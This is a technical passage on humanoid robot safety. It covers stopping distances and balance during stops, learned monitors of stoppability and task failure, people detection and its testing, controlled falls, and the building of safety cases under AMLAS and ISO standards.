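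A robot walking towards the curtain shortens the gap further. The table assumes that the robot walks at 0.5 m/s and, to be cautious, that it does not slow down until the end of the stopping time.

| | $T=1.1$ s | $T=1.3$ s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's approach, $KT$ | 1.76 m | 2.08 m |
| Reach through the curtain, $C$ | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
| Robot's own advance | 0.55 m | 0.65 m |
| Total | 2.44 m | 2.86 m |

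These distances are large for a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m. If the curtain runs along a 3 m side, the cell is only 1.5 m deep, so no point inside it is far enough away. The curtain would have to stand almost a metre outside the cell to protect people even from a robot at the back. If the curtain closes a 1.5 m side, the robot can use only the last 0.56 m at the far end, or 0.14 m with the longer stopping time. To deal with the robot's advance, Ding and colleagues restrict its speed and the points it walks between.

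Faster electronics would help very little. Removing every delay before the robot starts to stop would save about 25 cm, while halving the time it then takes to stop would save just over a metre.

The calculation also assumes that the danger ends when the robot has stopped. If the stop may end in a fall, the tester has to add the robot's height to the distance. For the average humanoid, this brings the total to about 4 m, so in a small kitchen the robot would have to begin stopping before anyone entered.

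### Why the phase of the step matters

A walking robot cannot stop equally well at every moment. Engineers often estimate where it has to place a foot with a simple model that treats the body as a single mass at constant height $h$, moving forwards at speed $v$. The point where the foot has to be for the body to come to rest above it, called the capture point, lies ahead of the mass by

$$x_c = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}} .$$

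For a mass 0.7 m above the floor, this distance is 13 cm at 0.5 m/s and 27 cm at 1 m/s. If both feet are on the floor when the command arrives, one may already be far enough forward for the robot to slow down immediately. If one leg is swinging, the robot usually has to finish the step and put that foot down near the capture point first, because freezing with the leg in the air would make it fall.

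Ding and colleagues point out that stopping too hard can also unbalance the robot more than its balance controller can correct. A humanoid therefore has to stop as quickly as it can without losing its balance, whereas for most machines a quicker stop is safer. The separation distance has to be based on the longest stopping time, which is likely to occur when the robot is on one leg.

Testers should trigger stops at chosen points throughout the step. Suppose a robot falls only if the command arrives during one particular tenth of its step. There is a 28% chance that twelve stops at random moments would all miss that tenth. A programmed trigger that reads the joint angles can cover every tenth with ten stops.

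A balancing robot can still fall after it has stopped because, unlike a machine that stays still without power, it needs a working computer to stay upright. A software fault, a lost sensor signal or an overloaded motor can make it fall minutes later, perhaps while someone is reaching past it. For now, Ding and colleagues recommend limiting how often stops occur, keeping the walking speed low enough for the robot to recover, and physically protecting people from a falling robot.

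### Predicting whether a stop will work

If a humanoid can stop safely only from some states, it would help to know which. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network called PRISM to predict this. Three of the authors also worked on the Siemens cell. For each state $x$ of the robot, the network estimates

$$V(x)=\Pr(\text{the robot reaches its resting pose without a fall or collision}\mid \text{the stop begins in } x).$$

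The prediction applies to one stop controller, which here brings a G1 to an upright stance with its arms in a set position. The robot had to take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it elsewhere and release it.

1. Record the robot's states while it performs the task.
2. Load some of these states into a simulator, start the stop controller from each one, and label the state safe or unsafe according to the result.
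3. Train the network to predict the labels.
4. Find the kinds of states where it makes the largest errors, take more samples of them from new runs, and train it again.

Starting the simulated stops from recorded states avoids crashing a real robot thousands of times. The repeated sampling is a way to run fewer simulated stops on easy cases.

The team labeled 12,564 states, sampled at regular intervals from 54 simulated runs, and the stop failed from 28.7% of them. In most failures, the legs stayed still but the upper body hit something as the arms moved to their resting position. The stop controller had no information about the conveyor, so it could swing an arm into the conveyor. The danger was highest while the robot was picking up or putting down the object, but walking had a wide safety margin.

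This suggests changing the stop before relying on a network to predict when it will fail. A controller that held the arms in place, or moved them back along the path they had taken, might avoid many of the collisions. It would need its own tests, because arm movements also affect balance.

PRISM has a threshold, $\alpha$, that trades missed dangers against false alarms. These are its results in simulation.

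| Threshold | Unsafe states missed | Safe states flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.6% | 38.0% |
| 0.49 | 1.6% | 21.4% |
| 0.51 | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| 0.53 | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| 0.55 | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 0.57 | 18.5% | 1.1% |

The paper defines the threshold as the lowest acceptable chance of a safe stop, so higher values should be more cautious, but in these results lower values are more cautious. Anyone who reuses the method should check which way the threshold works.

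With 7,339 labelled states, PRISM recognised 87.9% of unsafe states. A network trained on evenly spaced samples recognised 78.3% with about the same number of labels, and 89.2% with 12,564. PRISM did better at equal numbers of labels partly because its samples came from 54 runs and the other network's from 30. Its near match with the larger data set, using 42% fewer simulated stops, is more convincing.

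The network recognised 74.7% of unsafe states when the floor had more grip than usual, compared with 88.8% under the default settings. On such a floor, the feet cannot slide slightly as the robot brakes, so it can tip over the edge of its feet. The training data contained few examples of such falls. A home robot would encounter the same kind of increase in grip when moving from polished wood to a rubber mat.

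In recordings from five new runs of the real G1, PRISM identified 94.1% of unsafe states but also flagged 30.0% of safe ones as unsafe. The team had labelled each recorded state by simulating a stop from it, so these figures measure agreement with the simulator, not how often the real robot would have fallen or hit something.

Sun and colleagues argue that PRISM can meet the requirements of SIL 2, a grade in another scale for protective functions, because it recognised more than 99% of unsafe states at its most cautious setting. SIL 2 allows a function that rarely has to act to fail in up to 1% of cases. But the 99% figure comes from simulation, and the robot was in an unsafe state for more than a quarter of its task. SIL 2 requires a function that has to act this often to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, and the study provides no evidence about that rate. In the later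 Siemens study, Ding and colleagues accept that a learned monitor of this kind does not provide a certifiable failure rate.

The team also proposes using the monitor to stop the robot before it enters an unsafe state. With the current stop controller, this would often interrupt the robot just as it reached for the object, so it might rarely finish the job. The team leaves connecting the monitor to the robot's controls for future work.

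### Agility's stop designs

Agility Robotics changed the stop design of its Digit robot as it gained experience. By the third generation, Digit's only protective function was a remote emergency-stop button. Someone had to notice the danger and press it, which takes most people far longer than the tenth of a second the electronics need in the Siemens cell.

Agility then added the external safety controller described earlier, which made Digit fall when communication failed. The Siemens team tested for this fault by cutting the radio link.

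In March 2025, Agility Robotics announced an onboard safety controller for its humanoid robot Digit, with functions at PL d, an emergency-stop button on the robot and a category 1 stop, according to the company's release on Business Wire. heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that the new system also has a safety protocol that carries stop signals and sensor readings without slowing the robot's control. The safety controller can intervene if the main software makes a bad decision, and Digit now makes a controlled stop if it loses its connection. Agility still considered this insufficient to protect people near the robot and kept Digit behind barriers.

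Digit still has to balance during the stop, and the PL d grade does not show how often it stays upright. Because it could still fall, there is good reason to keep the barriers. If someone claims the barriers are no longer needed, a tester should ask how many stops that claim is based on.

In September 2026, Agility presented Digit 5, the fifth generation of its robot, designed to work without barriers. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that it stops or sits down when people come too close, and warns them with lights and sounds before it moves. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. Neither report gives a stopping time or a number of trials. Digit 5 can carry about 50 pounds, up from 35, so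 testers should include stops with a full load held in front of the body, where it pulls the robot forwards.

The company has returned to using external equipment as an additional layer of protection. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Digit 5 will work with a portable stop control from FORT Robotics and with systems that help it detect people its own sensors miss. Agility plans to ship the robot in 2027. With a large fleet, testers also need to check that one person can stop the right robot, and that a fault in the shared system does not make every robot drop to its knees in busy aisles.

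### Sitting and kneeling

Sitting or kneeling lets the robot reach a state that needs no power. It also makes a later fall less violent, because lowering the centre of mass from about 80 cm to 40 cm halves the energy. As with halving the robot's mass, the remaining energy is still far too much for a person underneath, so kneeling helps mainly by making a fall less likely.

A robot takes time to lower itself to the floor, and the descent creates new hazards. A toddler may be sitting beside the robot's feet, or a hand may be on the floor where a knee is about to land. A knee carrying half the weight of a 66 kg robot would press down with about 320 N, more than twice the clamping limit for a hand. A robot on stairs or holding a hot pan may have no safe way to kneel. The hazard analysis therefore has to specify which stop applies in each situation, and testers have to try each stop with dummies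 both standing and on the floor.

### Controlled falls

Sometimes the robot cannot avoid a fall and can only influence how it lands. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two networks for this on the G1. One predicts falls from the robot's joint readings, tilt and turning speed. When it predicts that a fall is unavoidable, the other takes over from the walking policy and controls the landing.

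In simulation, the predictor gave an average of 0.41 s of warning before impact, with false alarms in 0.06% of stable states. Because the predictor runs 50 times a second, that rate would produce 108 false alarms an hour if each check were independent, and each could make the robot drop to the floor. Ordinary walking should produce far fewer, because false alarms tend to cluster and the test runs included deliberate disturbances. The real robot had no false alarms when the team pushed it gently, but those trials were too short to give an hourly rate.

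In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the average peak contact force was 4,036 N when the walking policy kept running, 3,138 N when the joints only resisted movement, and 1,279 N with the learned landing. On the real robot, the learned landing reduced the peak impulse, which combines force and duration, by 22.1% compared with joints that resisted movement. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, so it does not cover falls on stairs.

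These results concern damage to the robot. The training penalty for hitting the floor with the head or hands was 1,000 times that for the shins or shoulders, and it did not take people into account. The robot learned to extend its arms, brace with its elbows and twist its waist, any of which could strike someone standing beside it. Even the reduced force is more than four times the 280 N limit for a brief blow to the chest. The warning is also too short for a bystander to move away, since walking the length of the average humanoid takes about a second.

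*Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives priority to protecting the robot. It notes that a falling person may sacrifice an arm to protect the head, whereas damage to any part of a commercial robot can put it out of service and cost money to repair. A policy trained to avoid such damage could make the robot fall onto a person, whose body would cushion the landing.

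Padding protects a robot even when the power fails. In *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) covered a 42 kg humanoid with a material that is soft in normal use but stiffens under impact. The padded robot survived more than 30 falls, including some after a sudden loss of power, whereas one or two falls without padding caused serious damage. The team also trained the robot to land on its knees, where the padding was thicker.

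The padding also reduced the highest pressure when the robot's arm hit a punching bag, from 19.4 to 8.0 megapascals. That is still about six times the limit of 1.3 megapascals for the middle of the forehead. A punching bag does not deform like a head, so a tester would need to repeat the measurement with the instrument for contact tests.

Some researchers have tried to protect bystanders when a robot falls. *A multilayer reactive system for robots interacting with children with autism* (2016) cites earlier work in which NAO, a small humanoid, changed the direction of its fall to avoid injuring people in front of it. A full-size robot would have to do this within the half second or so before impact, and it would need the position of everyone nearby.

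## Detecting people and impending failures during operation

A safe stop protects someone only if it begins early enough. During operation, a runtime monitor triggers the stop or a call for help. It has to detect both a person who is too close and a policy that is about to fail, for instance by dropping a pan. Both checks are needed because either problem can occur without the other. A toddler can crawl towards the robot's feet while the policy is working perfectly, and the robot can lose its grip on a pan in an empty room just before someone walks in.

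### How Digit 5 responds to people

Agility's Digit 5 uses vision-based sensors to check continuously for people. When it detects someone, it can stop, sit down or move out of the way, Tangermann reports. Moving away lets the robot keep working but may take it towards another person, so testers should stage encounters with two people as well as one.

The software that detects people runs on IGX Thor, an NVIDIA computer module inside the robot, according to Agility Robotics. NVIDIA says in *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* that the module contains AI processors and a "safety island", a small processor with its own power, clock and connections. If the AI software crashes, the island should still be able to send a stop command. One version of Halos, the safety software NVIDIA supplies with the module, runs AI programs and safety-critical programs in separate virtual machines.

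NVIDIA also offers an open-source design for cameras mounted around a worksite, which shows how the parts of such a system fit together.

1. A neural network finds and tracks people in the video and reports events, such as a person entering a marked area.
2. A second program checks the video for conditions that make the network unreliable, such as a covered lens, a lost connection or lighting unlike the training data.
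3. A third program combines the events from several cameras and discards those that are too uncertain or too old.
4. On the safety island, a short program with a fixed set of states decides whether the robot should stop, change speed or carry on.

NVIDIA's example is a forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When external cameras show nobody in the loading area, the system switches off the forklift's own protection, then switches it back on when a worker enters or the video degrades. This speeds up loading, but if the cameras miss a worker, neither the cameras nor its own sensors will stop the forklift. External cameras are less risky around a humanoid if they can stop the robot but can't cancel a stop triggered by its own sensors.

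The third step also needs careful testing. Discarding uncertain events reduces false alarms, but a half-hidden child is likely to produce uncertain events.

### A learned detector inside a safety function

Performance levels are based on hardware failure rates. In the emergency stop from the Siemens example, two contactors rarely stick at the same moment, so the second can usually cut the power if the first fails. A second copy of a neural network doesn't add this protection, because both copies, and every other robot in the fleet, make the same mistake when they receive the same image.

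A company can therefore calculate a failure rate for the chip and the stop circuit, but it has to measure how often the network misses people. It also needs a check, like the one in step 2, that detects when conditions differ from those during the measurements. Agility Robotics similarly says that a company using AI in safety functions should measure the AI's performance, including how well the system detects the AI's own failures, and keep monitoring deployed robots for new conditions and declining accuracy. Neither Agility's account nor NVIDIA's gives a rate of missed people.

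A single average rate would not be enough anyway. A tester needs the rate for each kind of situation in the operating conditions.

| What to vary or measure | Cases to include |
|---|---|
| Distance | The full stopping distance, and right beside the robot, below the cameras' view |
| Lighting | Dusk, direct sun, a lamp behind the person |
| Posture | Standing, sitting, crawling, lying down |
| Occlusion | Half behind a sofa, under a blanket, behind a box that the robot is carrying |
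| Time to react | From the moment the person comes into view to the stop command |

Four cases each for distance, lighting, posture and occlusion make 256 combinations. To show a miss rate below 1% in every combination, a tester would need 300 encounters without a miss for each, or 76,800 in all. In practice, testers have to concentrate on the combinations in which the robot is most likely to miss a person.

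### From missed images to missed people

Suppose the network checks ten images a second and misses a visible person in 5% of them. Someone walks towards the robot and is in view for one second before the robot must begin to stop. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten images is

$$0.05^{10}\approx 10^{-13},$$

or one encounter in ten trillion.

Now suppose that in 1% of encounters the person is a child under a blanket, whom the network misses in every image. In the other 99% it misses about 4% of images, so the overall rate per image is still 5%. The robot now misses one person in 100, which is 100 billion times the first answer. If $m$ is the miss rate per image in a particular encounter and $k$ the number of images, the miss rate per encounter is

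$$\mathbb{E}[m^{k}],\quad\text{not}\quad (\mathbb{E}[m])^{k}.$$

The average of $m^k$ depends almost entirely on the few encounters in which $m$ is close to 1. Even in ordinary encounters, images taken a tenth of a second apart look similar. If ten of them provide only as much information as two independent images, the robot misses one person in 400.

Testers should therefore count missed encounters rather than missed images. If a robot meets people twice an hour and every miss counts as a dangerous failure, keeping dangerous failures below one per million hours means missing fewer than one encounter in two million. Showing that by trials alone would take about six million encounters without a miss.

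Some systems require several detections in a row before they react, to avoid stopping when they mistake a coat on a chair for a person. Waiting for three more images adds 0.3 s, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s comes 48 cm closer.

### Signs that a policy is about to fail

Some failure detectors look for unfamiliar inputs. They take the features that the policy's network computes from the camera images and measure how far these lie from the features in the training data. A common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

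$$D^2=(f-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu),$$

where $f$ is the current list of features, $\mu$ their average in training and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. With a single feature that averages 10 in training and has a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is three standard deviations away and $D^2$ is 9. This approach needs no recordings of failures. It can, however, raise an alarm for a cup of an unfamiliar colour that the robot would have carried without trouble.

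Other detectors measure disagreement between planned movements. The policy can produce several chunks from the same image, and a wide spread suggests that it has no consistent plan. Generating many chunks takes a lot of computing, but *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison that takes less. Most policies, including HumiAct, plan more steps than they carry out before planning again. The detector compares the leftover steps with the start of the next chunk and divides the difference by the speed of the movement, because a 2 cm disagreement matters more when the hand is placing a cup than when it is crossing the room. It also averages the result over time, since a single change of plan is normal.

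A third approach trains a small network to recognise failure from the policy's internal features. *SAFE* (2025) found that the features of failing attempts at different tasks group together, so a detector trained on some tasks can work on others. The table shows how the best version of each approach did in its simulated tests. The score is the chance that the method rates a failed attempt as more likely to fail than a successful one, so guessing would score 50%.

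| Signal | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from recorded successes and failures | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| Disagreement between ten sampled actions | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Small network trained on successes and failures | 82.3% | 78.0% |

The trained network did only about one percentage point better than the distance comparison on familiar tasks and about four points better on new ones.

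A detector that reads the policy's features is not independent of the policy. If the camera freezes, both receive the same outdated image, and the features may look normal.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Each detector produces a score and triggers an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Conformal calibration sets this threshold from data.

1. Collect $n$ successful attempts that the detector did not train on.
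2. Note the highest score in each attempt and sort these scores from low to high.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the permitted share of successful attempts with a false alarm.
4. Set the threshold at score number $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ in the sorted list.

With 99 attempts and $\alpha$ at 10%, $k$ is 90. A new score can fall below all 99 scores, between two neighboring ones or above them all, which makes 100 possible places. The highest score of a new successful attempt is equally likely to fall in any of these places, and only ten of the places are above the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is at most 10%.

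The number of successful calibration attempts determines how low the false-alarm limit can be set. A 1% limit needs at least 99 successful attempts, and a 0.1% limit needs 999. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) leaves out the correction for small samples and therefore describes its error level as approximate. With 20 attempts and a 10% limit, leaving out the correction means using the 18th score instead of the 19th, which raises the false-alarm rate from just under 10% to about 14%.

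*SAFE* and *FailureSpot* (2026), a detector designed to find when a failure begins, let the threshold vary during an attempt. Seligmann and colleagues keep it constant because some of their tasks vary greatly in length.

The guarantee assumes that new attempts are exchangeable with the calibration attempts, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. Attempts in a laboratory kitchen are not exchangeable with attempts in a customer's dark, cluttered kitchen. To reduce this mismatch, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026, *SAFECAST*) add attempts with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data.

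This raised the detector's F1 score from 0.41 to 0.54 on a real arm running the policy π0. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right. An alarm that always sounded would have scored higher, at 0.73, because most attempts failed. With a second policy, the detector's score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the constant alarm.

The guarantee also covers only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would meet it too, while missing nearly all failures.

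### Detection rates and warning time

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) set limits on both kinds of error. Their detector, VLA-TuG, reads the internal features of a vision-language-action model. They trained it on the part of each failed attempt before the mistake, reasoning that a detector trained on later images would learn to recognize a dropped cup rather than what leads to one. An AI model marked when each mistake became apparent in the videos.

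The calibration accepts a threshold only if the data show, with 90% confidence, that it meets both the limit on false alarms and a minimum rate of timely detection. Otherwise it returns no threshold. The reported figures are averages for the accepted thresholds in simulation.

| Limit on false alarms | False alarms, familiar tasks | Failures caught in time, familiar tasks | False alarms, new tasks | Failures caught in time, new tasks |
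|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.3% | 39.2% | 9.8% | 27.1% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 58.1% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| 30% | 15.2% | 68.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 31.1% | 84.5% | 59.2% | 77.6% |

For each of these limits, the method returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs. This is useful because the developer learns before deployment that the detector is not good enough for the job.

Podolinsky and colleagues also tested ordinary conformal calibration with a 20% limit on false alarms. On familiar tasks, the false alarm rate averaged 19.2% but stayed within the limit in only 57% of runs. They treat this as a weakness, though ordinary conformal calibration guarantees only that the rate will meet the limit on average over many calibrations. On new tasks the guarantee did fail, with false alarms averaging 37.2%.

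Results on a real arm were much weaker. The team recorded 399 attempts at eight tasks. Averaged across false-alarm rates up to 40%, VLA-TuG caught 25.8% of failures in time on tasks left out of training, compared with 25.1% for an earlier *SAFE* detector and about 20% expected from random alarms. These figures are imprecise because each calibration had only 12 to 14 successful attempts.

An alarm counts as "in time" if it comes no later than the mistake, so an alarm at the moment the cup slips is a success. A humanoid that needs up to 1.3 s to stop would need the alarm at least that long before the mistake. The researchers checked how the results change if the mistake is placed one or two seconds later, but they didn't try placing it earlier, which would have shown how many alarms leave time to act. The most common failure on the real arm, a bad grasp, happened 4.7 s into the attempt on average,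 so a useful warning would have to come within about the first 3.4 s.

Seligmann and colleagues measure detection time as a share of the attempt and count a missed failure as 100%. On six real tasks with two policies, their combined detector averaged between 8% and 49%, depending on the task and policy. It added 1 to 3 ms to each planning step, which took 77 ms with one policy and 136 ms with the other without it.

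The detector's two signals are good at catching different failures. Disagreement between chunks reveals jerky, erratic movement, while unfamiliar features are better at detecting a robot that endlessly repeats a failed action. Even together, they can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, and Seligmann and colleagues warn against relying on the detector alone around people.

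All these studies used robot arms and looked for task failures. A detector trained to predict task failure would not be expected to raise an alarm if a robot smoothly handed hot tea to a toddler, because the robot would have completed its task. PRISM addresses a separate problem, predicting whether a walking robot can still stop safely.

### The cost of false alarms

A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable in a study can make a reliable robot unusable. If a share $r$ of attempts fail, the chance that an alarm is right is

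$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{r\,d}{r\,d+(1-r)\,a},$$

where $d$ is the share of failures the detector catches and $a$ the share of successful attempts in which it raises a false alarm. In the simulated tests of VLA-TuG, about 58% of attempts failed. On new tasks with the 30% limit, about 78% of alarms were right.

A robot ready for a home should fail far less often. If it fails once in 100 attempts and the detector performs as in that row of the table ($d$ = 50.6%, $a$ = 24.5%), only 2% of alarms would signal a real failure. If the robot does 100 small tasks a day, the detector would raise about 24 false alarms daily and catch one real failure every two days.

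Each false alarm is also somewhat dangerous if the robot responds with a full stop. If one stop in 1,000 ended in a fall, 24 unnecessary stops a day would cause a fall about every six weeks. The owner would probably switch the monitor off long before then. It is better to match the response to the evidence. A high failure score might only make the robot slow its hand or put down what it is holding, while a person within the stopping distance would trigger a full stop.

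### Handing over to a teleoperator

An alarm can also call a teleoperator, who can help a robot that is stuck but would respond too slowly to prevent most injuries. If an operator needed ten seconds to connect and understand the scene, a robot walking at 0.5 m/s would cover five metres in that time. The robot therefore has to reach a safe state by itself and hold it until the operator is ready.

Delay still matters after the handover. If images and commands take 0.3 s to make the round trip, a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 15 cm before the operator's correction reaches it. The speed limits and safety filter on the robot must therefore stay active, and the robot must stop safely if the connection drops. The operator may also be unable to see the problem, for example when steam on the lens caused the alarm and blurs the operator's picture too.

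An alert that identified the type of failure, such as a bad grasp, would save the operator time. VLA-TuG attempts this, but its accuracy on new tasks with the real arm was 21.7%, compared with 20% for guessing, so an operator could not rely on it.

False alarms also determine how many operators a company needs. If 100 robots each raise 24 false alarms a day and each alarm takes two minutes to resolve, operators spend 80 hours a day on them, or ten eight-hour shifts. If several alarms came at once, some robots would have to wait. A tester should measure the longest wait at busy times as well as the average, and check that a robot can safely hold its position, and whatever it is carrying, for that long.

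### Testing the monitor

If a monitor never raises an alarm, the robot may be safe or the monitor may be broken. Testers check whether the monitor works by deliberately causing the problems it should detect, which is called fault injection.

| Injected fault | What it imitates | Response to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cover one camera | Steam, dirt or a hand on the lens | The robot slows down or stops |
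| Repeat an old image | A frozen camera | The system rejects the image within a set time |
| Delay the message that a person has entered | A busy network | The robot does not continue as if the area were empty |
| Dim the lights gradually | Dusk | The fallback begins before the detector starts missing people |
| Halt the monitor program | A software crash | The safety controller stops the robot |

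The repeated image is a particularly important test because it looks normal, so the system can detect the repetition only from information outside the picture, such as a frame number or time stamp. If the delayed message was the only sign that a person had entered, the system must treat the gap in messages as a reason to stop, as well as discarding the message as too old.

NVIDIA's design includes a way to run many such tests with its Isaac Sim simulator, which feeds artificial camera streams to the real safety computer and takes the computer's commands back into the simulation. The chip can also check its own logic and memory for hidden faults. Neither test shows how well the network recognises people in real homes, and simulated people may be easier to detect than real ones.

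Staged encounters fill part of that gap. A motorised dummy approaches the robot at walking speed, comes round a corner, crawls from behind a sofa or lies under a blanket. The tester records where the robot first detects the dummy, when the stop command is sent and how close the robot and dummy get. Repeating the encounter with a large box in the robot's arms shows whether the load blocks its view.

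A robot can fail to stop in time even with a perfect detector. If detection takes 0.3 s and stopping takes 1.3 s, a walking person covers 2.56 m before the robot is still, so someone who enters through a doorway 2 m away reaches the robot before it stops. In that case, the company has to make the robot stop faster, add a sensor beyond the door or keep the robot away from the doorway.

To test the failure detector, testers can move the cup while the hand is reaching for it, replace it with an unfamiliar object or command the gripper to open early. They should record how many seconds pass between the alarm and the failure, and keep these test situations out of the calibration data. Retraining the policy changes the internal features that the detector uses, so they also have to retrain and recalibrate the detector after each policy update. This takes little computing, since VLA-TuG trains in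 under seven seconds on one graphics card. Most of the work is collecting new attempts, including enough failures to show that the detector still detects them.

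## The safety case, standards and certification

A safety case combines test results into a structured argument that the robot is safe enough for its stated operating conditions. The results may include contact measurements, thousands of simulated runs, 300 clean trips across a kitchen and a log of staged encounters with a dummy. Each result concerns one part of the robot under particular conditions. Setting out the argument that connects them lets an outside assessor check the reasoning as well as the numbers.

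### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops before it reaches a child". Evidence is something an assessor can inspect, such as the log of staged encounters. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it must include reasons why a motorised dummy in a test flat is a good enough stand-in for a toddler in a customer's flat.

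Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. At each branch, the assessor asks whether all the narrower claims could be true and the broader one still false. For example, a robot could detect every child and always stop in time, but then lose its balance and fall on a child standing nearby. Safety engineers call such a gap a defeater.

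Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades, but the method can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. A humanoid company with a few thousand incident-free hours could easily make the same mistake. The company can reduce this risk by having someone outside the development team look for defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong), and by recording each doubt and how it was dealt with.

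### AMLAS and its successors

In an ordinary safety case, engineers can trace a requirement to the code that meets it, but a neural network has no such code. In 2021 the University of York published a method for this problem, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Its six stages, applied to a network that detects children, are roughly as follows.

1. **Scope.** Describe the network's job in the robot and the hazards that depend on it.
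2. **Requirements.** Turn the hazards into measurable targets, such as missing fewer than 1% of encounters with a child within three metres, including at dusk.
3. **Data.** Show that the images cover those situations. Keep separate sets for training, for the developers' own tests and for final verification.
4. **Learning.** Justify the choice of network and training method, and record the alternatives.
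5. **Verification.** Test the finished network on data that its developers have not used.
6. **Deployment.** Show that it performs as well on the robot, with the robot's own cameras, processor and delays.

Each stage of AMLAS produces evidence and a template for the corresponding part of the safety argument. AMLAS suits a child detector because people can label each image with the right answer. It suits a vision-language-action model less well because many different movements can be correct. It also assumes that the hazards and safety requirements of the whole robot have already been defined. York's later method, SACE (2022), covers the whole robot, including what it does when it leaves its operating conditions.

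AMLAS-RL (2025) adapts the AMLAS stages to reinforcement learning, where the training data come from a simulator and a reward, so developers must justify both in the safety argument. Its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding. A safety argument for a humanoid's whole-body controller would be much harder to make, because the robot also has to balance and simulators model its foot contacts poorly.

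ISO has a working draft, ISO 26264-1, that may eventually become a standard for the quality, security and privacy of humanoid training, validation and test data.

### A safety case for carrying a cup

Nobody can show that a robot will never injure a child, so a safety claim must state a rate and operating conditions. Suppose a company claims that its robot, while carrying a cup, injures a child less than once in a million hours. The operating conditions are that the robot stays on one floor, the cup has a lid, the drink is too cool to scald, and the robot sits down when a small child comes within two metres. The main claim rests on six narrower ones.

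| Narrower claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The drink cannot scald | Ordinary tests of a temperature sensor that blocks the task | Someone may top up the cup afterwards |
| The robot detects a child in time | Staged encounters with dummies | A child under a blanket or below the cameras |
| It then sits down safely | Calculated failure rates for the stop circuit, and real stop trials | The balance controller has no known failure rate |
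| Any contact stays within the limits | Unit tests of the speed cap, and impact measurements | The limits come from adults |
| The robot does not fall on a child | Simulation, adversarial search and hours of real use | Too few hours, and no real toddlers |
| It does nothing else harmful with the cup | Edited scenes in a world model, and trials with a dummy | Situations that nobody thought of |

The fall claim shows how the parts combine. Suppose the robot has walked for 3,000 hours without falling, so the 95% upper bound is one fall in 1,000 hours. If a child is within reach for 5% of that time, and every fall within reach causes an injury, the bound on injuries is

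$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times 0.05=\frac{1}{20{,}000}\ \text{per hour},$$

which is 50 times the target. Now suppose that 300 staged encounters without a miss put the share of undetected children below 1%. If sitting down removes the danger from the others, the bound becomes one injury in two million hours, which meets the target for falls. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the combined figure holds with only about 90% confidence.

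An assessor should challenge the multiplication because it assumes that falls and failures to detect a child are independent. A toddler who pulls on the robot's leg may both cause a fall and be too low for the cameras to see. If half of the falls that the bound permits happened this way, there would be one injury every 2,000 hours, which is 500 times the target rate. More hours of testing in an empty flat would not rule this out. The company would need trials in which a weighted dummy pulls on the leg, or a sensor that detects a child at the robot's feet.

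The last claim in the table is the weakest part of the argument, regardless of the results for the other five. It has no number, and it depends on the hazard analysis being complete, but a test set can cover only the situations its makers imagined.

### Standards for workplaces

Standards set accepted requirements for known hazards, so companies don't have to argue everything from scratch. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) points out that the rules that apply depend on how a robot is used, not on its appearance. The same humanoid can fall under one standard on a production line and another in a hotel lobby.

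| Standard | Robots covered | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, Parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that need active control to balance | Committee draft |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots, including those in homes | 2014 edition in force, revision unpublished |
| UL 3300 | Service, education and entertainment robots | Published |
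| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | Working draft |

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 states explicitly the functional safety requirements that earlier editions mostly implied. It also adds robot classes with matching test methods, and requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The standard does not cover robots that the public, children or untrained adults can reach, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025).

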